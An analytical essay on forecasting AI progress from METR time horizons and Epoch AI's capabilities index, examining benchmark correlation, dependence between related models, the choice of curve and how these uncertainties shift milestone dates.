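Frontier models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, maths contests, competitive programming and METR's own tasks, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, but they were growing at a similar rate. METR found no domain where progress was clearly slower than exponential.

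Agreement between benchmarks is good evidence that METR's trend doesn't come from an odd choice of tasks, because the other benchmarks have different authors, subjects and scoring methods. Models that do well in one field also tend to do well in others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between those in the same field and 0.68 between those in different fields. If nine benchmarks had unrelated errors, each as likely to overstate growth as to understate it, all nine would overstate it only one time in 512.

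The growth rates still differ a lot. A horizon that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in a year, while one that doubles every six months grows fourfold. The eight doublings between o1 and a one-month horizon would take 16 months at the faster rate and four years at the slower one. The comparison is therefore much better evidence for exponential growth than for any particular milestone date.

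The estimates also share some assumptions. Where only an overall score was public, METR assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on METR's own tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, this assumption made growth look faster than a fit to the more detailed results. Several of the human times come from one person, Thomas Kwa, who timed himself on 28 questions from the MATH benchmark and used his own practice times for programming problems. METR also warns that researchers may tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect rapid progress.

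Tesla's driving software is the clearest exception, with a doubling time of about 20 months. It is also a separate system from the language models behind the other trends. But driving differs from answering questions in many other ways, so we can't tell from this one case how much of the agreement elsewhere comes from testing the same models.

### More tests of the same models

A simple equation separates what more benchmarks can fix from what they can't. Suppose that model i's score on benchmark k is

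$$y_{ik} = a_k + bt_i + m_i + u_{ik}.$$

The model part, m, is how far the model lies above or below the trend on every benchmark. The benchmark part, u, is the extra deviation on one benchmark, for example because its questions happen to suit that model. If an analyst averages K benchmarks and fits a line, and the deviations of different models are unrelated, the variance of the slope is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat b) = \frac{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_u^2/K}{\sum (t_i - \bar t)^2}.$$

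Adding benchmarks shrinks the second term in the numerator and leaves the first unchanged. If a new training method put o1 ahead of the trend on every kind of test, a hundred benchmarks would measure o1's lead precisely but wouldn't show how often such methods appear.

The model part's share of the variance equals the correlation between two benchmarks after removing the time trend. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, reports an average correlation of 0.79 among twelve benchmarks. Some of this correlation arises because newer models do better on everything. Release date explains about half of the variation in the benchmarks' main common factor, and removing that half leaves a correlation of roughly 0.65. Zhu also cites Ryan Kearns's study of an older leaderboard, which found a correlation of 0.48 after adjusting for model size instead of release date.

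The table uses both values. Each entry is the standard error of the slope relative to a trend based on one benchmark.

| Number of benchmarks | Model share 0.48 | Model share 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| No limit | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Adding an unlimited number of benchmarks would reduce the standard error by only 19% to 31%. With twelve benchmarks already in use, adding more would reduce it by at most another 4%, whereas doubling the number of independent models over the same period would reduce it by 29%.

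These shares may be too high for frontier trends because leaderboards include many weak models, which differ from one another more than record-setting models do. If the model part made up only 20% of the variance, unlimited benchmarks would reduce the standard error by 55%, but the remaining 45% would still come from the models.

Measurement error in the ECI is not negligible either, despite its many benchmarks. In the edition behind Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up, the interval for o3 is 143.9 to 148.9. The intervals for the record-setting reasoning models imply a typical error of 1.5 points if they are 95% intervals, or 1.8 if they are 90% intervals. Yet the same models' scores scatter around a straight line by only 1.3 points. Unrelated errors alone would produce more scatter than that, so the models probably share some of their errors. A different set of benchmarks can help reveal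 these shared errors, which is one of the best reasons to compare trends.

### One main factor across twelve benchmarks

Zhu's paper also shows that closely related models can affect conclusions about benchmarks. It uses a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis. Each row is a configuration, meaning a model at one reasoning or effort setting, so one model can appear several times. Ninety-six configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks, four of which test work such as professional tasks and banking requests.

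Zhu used factor analysis, which estimates a few hidden variables that could explain why benchmark scores rise and fall together. In an analysis with three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, the part of the variation that benchmarks share. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in that factor (R² = 0.505). The twelve benchmarks would count as only about 1.6 independent benchmarks under the eigenvalue formula that Pennell and Reichler applied to climate models.

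Zhu fitted a time trend to each benchmark and repeated the analysis on the residuals. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, so some of the apparent agreement between benchmarks may arise because scores on all of them rise over time. But the size of the fall is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to +32.7 percentage points.

Before the analysis, Zhu set a threshold of 15 points for this drop. The drop was 14.9 points, so the test failed. Zhu then merged near-duplicates by keeping only the highest-scoring configuration of each model, which reduced the 96 rows to 89. The first factor's share before adjusting for date rose to 90.2%, the drop after adjusting grew to 24.1 points, and the test passed.

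Dropping seven rows had reversed the test's result. Zhu kept the 96 configurations as the main analysis and reported the test as failed. The paper is inconsistent about the original plan. Its main text describes the merged data as a robustness check, but an appendix lists the plan's primary unit as one row per model, and the test would have passed with that unit.

Neither verdict deserves much weight, because both 14.9 and 24.1 are well inside the wide interval and Zhu had based the threshold partly on a misreading of Kearns's results. The change in the first factor's share is more informative. It shows how sensitive such a statistic can be to a few related rows, and that removing near-duplicates can strengthen a result.

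Zhu also predicted each of the four work benchmarks from the other eleven. A single average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. Using three factors instead of the average reduced mean squared error by nearly the same amount with all configurations (0.037) and after merging them into one row per model (0.038). This suggests that benchmarks carry some information that a single index misses, although the average did better when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees.

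### Benchmarks inside other benchmarks

METR's trend and the ECI also share data. Epoch AI lists METR's time horizons among the ECI's 59 benchmarks, so a change in METR's tasks can affect both trends.

The measures in Epoch AI's study of whether progress accelerated also overlap. Besides the ECI, the study used three measures: METR's horizons, WeirdML and a mathematics index. The current ECI includes the first two and the main benchmarks in the third. METR's comparison across domains used Epoch AI's scores for GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, which are also ECI inputs.

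In a simplified case where an index gives K benchmarks equal weight and their errors are unrelated, the index's error has a correlation of 1/√K with the error of any one benchmark. This correlation is 0.13 for a model with scores on all 59 benchmarks and 0.5 for a model with four, the minimum for inclusion. For a well-tested model, the direct overlap between the index and a benchmark probably matters less than the fact that both measure the same model.

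A high correlation between a benchmark and the ECI is weak evidence because the benchmark is one of the index's inputs. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and individual benchmarks, and notes that strong correlations are expected for this reason.

Close agreement between measures can still be useful for prediction. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used Anthropic's own version of the ECI to estimate a time horizon of about 40 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR's tasks could not measure directly. But the better one measure predicts another, the less new information the second provides. Todd suggests that the ECI and time horizons may agree because both rely heavily on coding tasks.

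### Could the benchmarks have caused the acceleration?

METR's time horizons and the ECI both started to rise faster in 2024. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that this may be a shared measurement artefact. A small gain in ability raises scores more on some benchmarks than on others. If it raises them more on harder benchmarks, steady progress can look like an acceleration once models reach them.

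About a quarter of METR's tasks are very short software actions, and most of the others involve many steps. Suppose one model completes a single step 90% of the time and another 95%. Their scores on one-step tasks are close, but on tasks that require ten successful steps in a row, the first succeeds 35% of the time and the second 60%. Lewis observes that scores on METR's tasks began to rise faster at about the point where models had mastered the short ones.

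To explain the acceleration in the ECI, Lewis points to the many new maths, coding and reasoning benchmarks released around the same time as reasoning models. He estimates that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. The new benchmarks may also have tilted the index towards the skills reasoning models were best at. WeirdML, a single benchmark that separates models less sharply, showed no acceleration, which fits his explanation.

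Averaging across benchmarks would not remove an artefact of this kind. The variance formula divides the benchmark part by K because it assumes that errors on different benchmarks are unrelated. If newer benchmarks all exaggerate recent progress, the average across 59 benchmarks exaggerates it too.

Lewis calls his evidence "far from conclusive". The ECI estimates how sharply each benchmark separates models, so it may already have corrected for the difference. Benchmarks that are much too easy or too hard for most models can appear less sharp because scores bunch near the top or bottom. However, the correction depends on every benchmark following the same S-shaped curve, and the data are too sparse to test this well. The argument challenges the acceleration more than the long-run growth, since a change in benchmarks during 2024 can't explain progress before then.

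In the discussion under the post, one reader suggested testing the argument by refitting the ECI with other curve shapes, or by using only benchmarks that already existed when each model came out. Lewis expected the acceleration to survive both changes and the second to weaken it only slightly. He said this would not prove the acceleration was real, but that its disappearance would be much stronger evidence against it. Another reader wrote that nearly everyone who works on these measures agrees with Lewis about their limits.

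A third reader argued that the ECI and time horizons express the same thing in different units, because steady gains on the index correspond to exponential growth in horizons. Lewis finds a similar relationship within METR's data, where each additional 6% of tasks completed corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. This explains why the ECI chart shows a straight line and the time-horizon chart a steep curve. The ECI and METR's trend are dependent because they share models and some test results. The correspondence alone doesn't make them dependent, since a Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer can give separate readings.

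## Is dependence a large uncertainty beside the others?

Dependence matters more for some claims than for others. If other uncertainties already make a forecast interval two years wide, correlation between same-day releases adds about a week. But when an analyst tests whether progress has sped up since 2024, dependence can raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%.

### The case that it is second-order

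Kwa and colleagues estimate that AI models would reach a one-month time horizon in mid-2029 if their long-run trend continues, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval accounts for uncertainty from the limited number of tasks, runs and models. The researchers attribute most of their uncertainty to future changes in the trend and to whether results on METR's tasks carry over to real work, which the interval does not include.

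They give several reasons why the trend might change. Training models to act over many steps may have given a one-off boost, or may keep speeding up growth. Limits on computing power could slow growth, and AI that does AI research could speed it up, probably once horizons reach tens of hours. An AI that could do every task a human expert can would have an infinite horizon, so growth would have to become faster than exponential before such an AI arrived.

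The AI Futures timelines model, which forecasts when AI will automate coding, has a parameter for how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa shows that changing this parameter alone can move the date from 2028 to 2050. There is little data to set the parameter, and no correction for correlated models moves the date by close to 22 years.

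Applying the results to real work also adds years to the forecast. On a few of METR's own programming issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and AI success rates fitted the contractors' times better. An AI with a one-month horizon by contractor time would therefore need another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings to reach one month by maintainer time. At 207 days per doubling, that takes 1.3 to 2.4 years. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR should have headlined its results on more realistic tasks.

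METR's March 2026 note ranks the uncertainties in a single model's horizon. The last column of this table shows how much each would shift a milestone date, assuming a doubling time of 131 days and the same percentage error for every model.

| Source, in METR's order | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Change in date |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | 131 days either way |
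| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 81 days later |
| Leaving out public tasks | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others | 97 days later at 40% |
| Noise in human task times | Perhaps 30% lower, possibly 0–60% | 67 days later, possibly 0–173 |

The note also mentions more complex statistical fits. Their effect is unclear, but they seem unlikely to move the estimates outside METR's intervals. The note doesn't rank dependence between models because it concerns the horizons of individual models, not the slope of a trend.

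Independent uncertainties combine as squares, so the largest one dominates. Suppose everything except the slope gave the date for an ECI score of 175 a 24-month interval. The slope's own interval was 3.5 months wide for independent models and 5 months wide with clustering by date. The combined widths are

$$\sqrt{24^2 + 3.5^2} = 24.3 \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{24^2 + 5^2} = 24.5 \text{ months}.$$

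Clustering adds 0.26 months, or about eight days.

### Four curves that fit equally well

Jonas Moss's reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, is the best evidence that the choice of curve matters. Moss estimated task difficulties, model abilities and the trend together, whereas METR first estimates each model's time horizon and then fits a line through the horizons. As in the ECI, each model has an ability and each task has a difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans take, but each task also has its own random deviation. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

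A model's ability θ depends on its release date t:

$$\theta_i = f(t_i) + v_i.$$

The function f is the trend, and v is a random effect specific to model i. Moss includes v because models released on the same date can differ in ability. He describes no correlation between the random effects of models from the same developer or of neighbouring releases.

He tried four shapes for f: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve that levels off. The four differed by at most about six points on a standard score for predicting left-out data, and all had a Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted success probabilities) of 0.067.

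Moss's straight-line fit gives a doubling time of about 131 days (4.3 months), with a 95% interval of roughly 113 to 155 days (3.7 to 5.1 months). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) also gives 131 days for models since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161. Moss warns that his intervals are too narrow because he treats the human task times as exact.

The curves imply quite different dates, shown here as averages with 95% intervals. The 125-year horizon is a possible threshold for AI Futures' automated coder.

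| Trend | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |

The S-curve almost never reaches either level. Moss also tried a curve that goes to infinity on a finite date, but the data barely constrained that date.

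The date also depends on the definition of success. Requiring the AI to complete a randomly chosen one-month task 80% of the time instead of 50% moves the straight line's date from September 2028 to October 2030. That two-year delay is uncertain because estimates of 80% horizons differ. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, fitted a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice METR's, while Moss found them far below METR's.

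A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would probably favour a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. Moss refitted all four curves to the longer series, and their scores were even closer, differing by about three points. The older models also produced a visible kink that no single smooth curve fitted well.

These results partly support the view that dependence is second-order. For the one-month horizon, the straight line and the quadratic are ten months apart, while the intervals around them are 14 and 19 months wide. For the 125-year horizon, they are 31 months apart, with intervals of 28 and 44 months. So the difference between curves is about as large as the uncertainty within a curve, which correlated deviations would increase.

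### How related models can imitate a bend

Suppose seven models come out at equal intervals over 15 months, the true doubling time is 207 days, and the last three models all have horizons twice as long as the trend predicts. A line fitted to the seven points then gives a doubling time of 131 days. Three independent models would rarely all exceed the trend by that much, but a single new training method, or a few tasks that suit all three, could lengthen all three horizons at once.

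Kwa and colleagues' 2024–2025 trend was based on seven models. Forecasting from it would move about half the probability for the arrival of a one-month horizon to late 2026 or 2027, so it matters whether those seven models show a real acceleration. If they fell into three or four groups, and the models in each group shared a single deviation, they would count as only three or four independent models.

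The next table shows how that affects a test of whether the recent slope differs from the earlier one. The table assumes that the earlier slope is known exactly and that the test would detect a real change 80% of the time with seven independent models.

| Effective sample size for the slope | True standard error, relative to seven independent models | Chance of detecting a real change, with the correct standard error | False alarms, with the textbook standard error |
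|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.00 | 80% | 5% |
| 4 | 1.32 | 56% | 14% |
| 3 | 1.53 | 45% | 20% |

An analyst who allows for dependence would miss a real acceleration about half the time, but ignoring it would lead to false reports of an acceleration or slowdown three or four times as often as intended.

Correlation that fades with time has a milder effect on the slope. For seven evenly spaced models, the effective sample size for the slope never falls below about 4.5. But this correlation also makes the residuals too small. With a correlation of 0.45 between neighbouring models, the true variance of the slope is 2.3 times the textbook figure, so false alarms are about as common as in the table's bottom row. If the deviations are a random walk, the textbook standard error is about a third of the true one, and false alarms occur roughly half the time.

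The evidence on individual models weakens in the same way. Kwa and colleagues report that o3 lies above their long-run trend with p = 0.006. If the standard error should have been twice as large, the p-value would rise to around 0.1. Epoch AI's finding of acceleration on three of four measures calls for similar caution, since reasoning training reached several developers within months.

Dependence doesn't explain all of Moss's result, though. His fit gives every model an independent deviation and still doesn't distinguish the four curves. Part of the reason may be how he compares them. If he scores the curves by leaving out one task result at a time, as is common for this kind of fit, his estimate of a model's ability still uses its results on all the other tasks. The trend then has little influence on the prediction, so all four curves score nearly the same. Leaving out whole models would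 test the curves more directly, and leaving out groups of related models would be a stricter test.

METR ranks the choice of tasks as the top source of uncertainty. That choice shifts many models' horizons together, so it is also partly a form of dependence, and the ranking therefore doesn't show that correlated residuals are unimportant.

### Fourteen tasks

*How to game the METR plot* objects to the small number of tasks rather than the small number of models. In 2025, frontier models had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of that length. The post argues that 14 tasks are too few to support large conclusions about when powerful AI will arrive, how far behind Chinese developers are or where to direct research.

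Its example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours. METR still estimated the model's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, because it failed every task between two and four hours, which pulled the whole success curve down. That range had only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests according to the post.

The topics of the tasks are public, and many of the tasks in this range involve cybersecurity or training machine-learning models, two areas developers already work on for commercial reasons. The post argues that a company could raise its horizon by training on similar problems, even unintentionally. If several companies did so at once, their models would all rise above the trend. METR's bootstrap couldn't show how much of the growth came from developers concentrating on that kind of task.

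The post's other criticism is that METR's S-shaped success curve almost guarantees an exponential trend. The author recovered much the same trend using only each model's overall accuracy and a fixed steepness for the curve.

In reply, a METR employee, speaking personally, replaced the S-curve with a straight line. The error bars became very large, but the trend stayed exponential. Another reader estimated each horizon only from tasks of similar length, which gave somewhat wider intervals and a similar trend. The post's author accepted that the curve probably didn't matter, and thought the overlap between METR's topics and developers' priorities was the greater risk.

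One reader pointed out that the evidence for exponential growth includes six years of models and similar trends on other datasets, as well as the tasks current models find difficult. Another answered that the industry has changed so much that the six-year trend says little about the future. Forecasters need a good measure of the recent trend, but they don't have one. An author of METR's paper disagreed with parts of the post but put the limited number and range of tasks near the top of his own list of problems.

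Both readers have a point, because they are defending different claims. Problems with 14 tasks can't overturn the finding of growth from seconds to hours. But with 14 tasks, one extra success raises a model's success rate on them by seven percentage points. Every model released in 2025 faced the same 14, so adding more models would not have averaged out a peculiarity of those tasks.

### When dependence matters

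Plausible trend curves give similar forecasts a few months ahead, and a forecaster predicting a benchmark score doesn't need to know whether the score reflects real work. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the scatter of individual models, errors in the tests and correlations between models. Dependence can therefore account for a large share of the uncertainty, though the total is small. Over several years, the shape of the curve and the meaning of the target matter more, and temporary correlations matter much less.

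An error also matters more when the data cover a shorter period. Kwa says it doesn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds, because the long-run slope would be similar. But an error of that size, 2.6 doublings, would be over 40% of the doublings from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5. Dependence among models can therefore weaken a claim that progress has recently accelerated much more than the claim that it has been roughly exponential since 2019.

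The case for treating dependence as a minor uncertainty is weakest when deviations from the trend are permanent. For the ECI target of 175, the interval was 19 months wide under a random walk with future shocks and 5.6 months wide under independent models around a fixed line. Combining each with the 24 months from other sources gives totals of 31 and 25 months.

In practice, the 24 months might already include some of those shocks. Kwa and colleagues list future changes in the trend among their main uncertainties, and a permanent advance that later models inherit is one such change. To estimate how often such advances happen, a forecaster has to count past advances rather than models. The arrival of reasoning training in 2024 counts as one advance, however many models use it.
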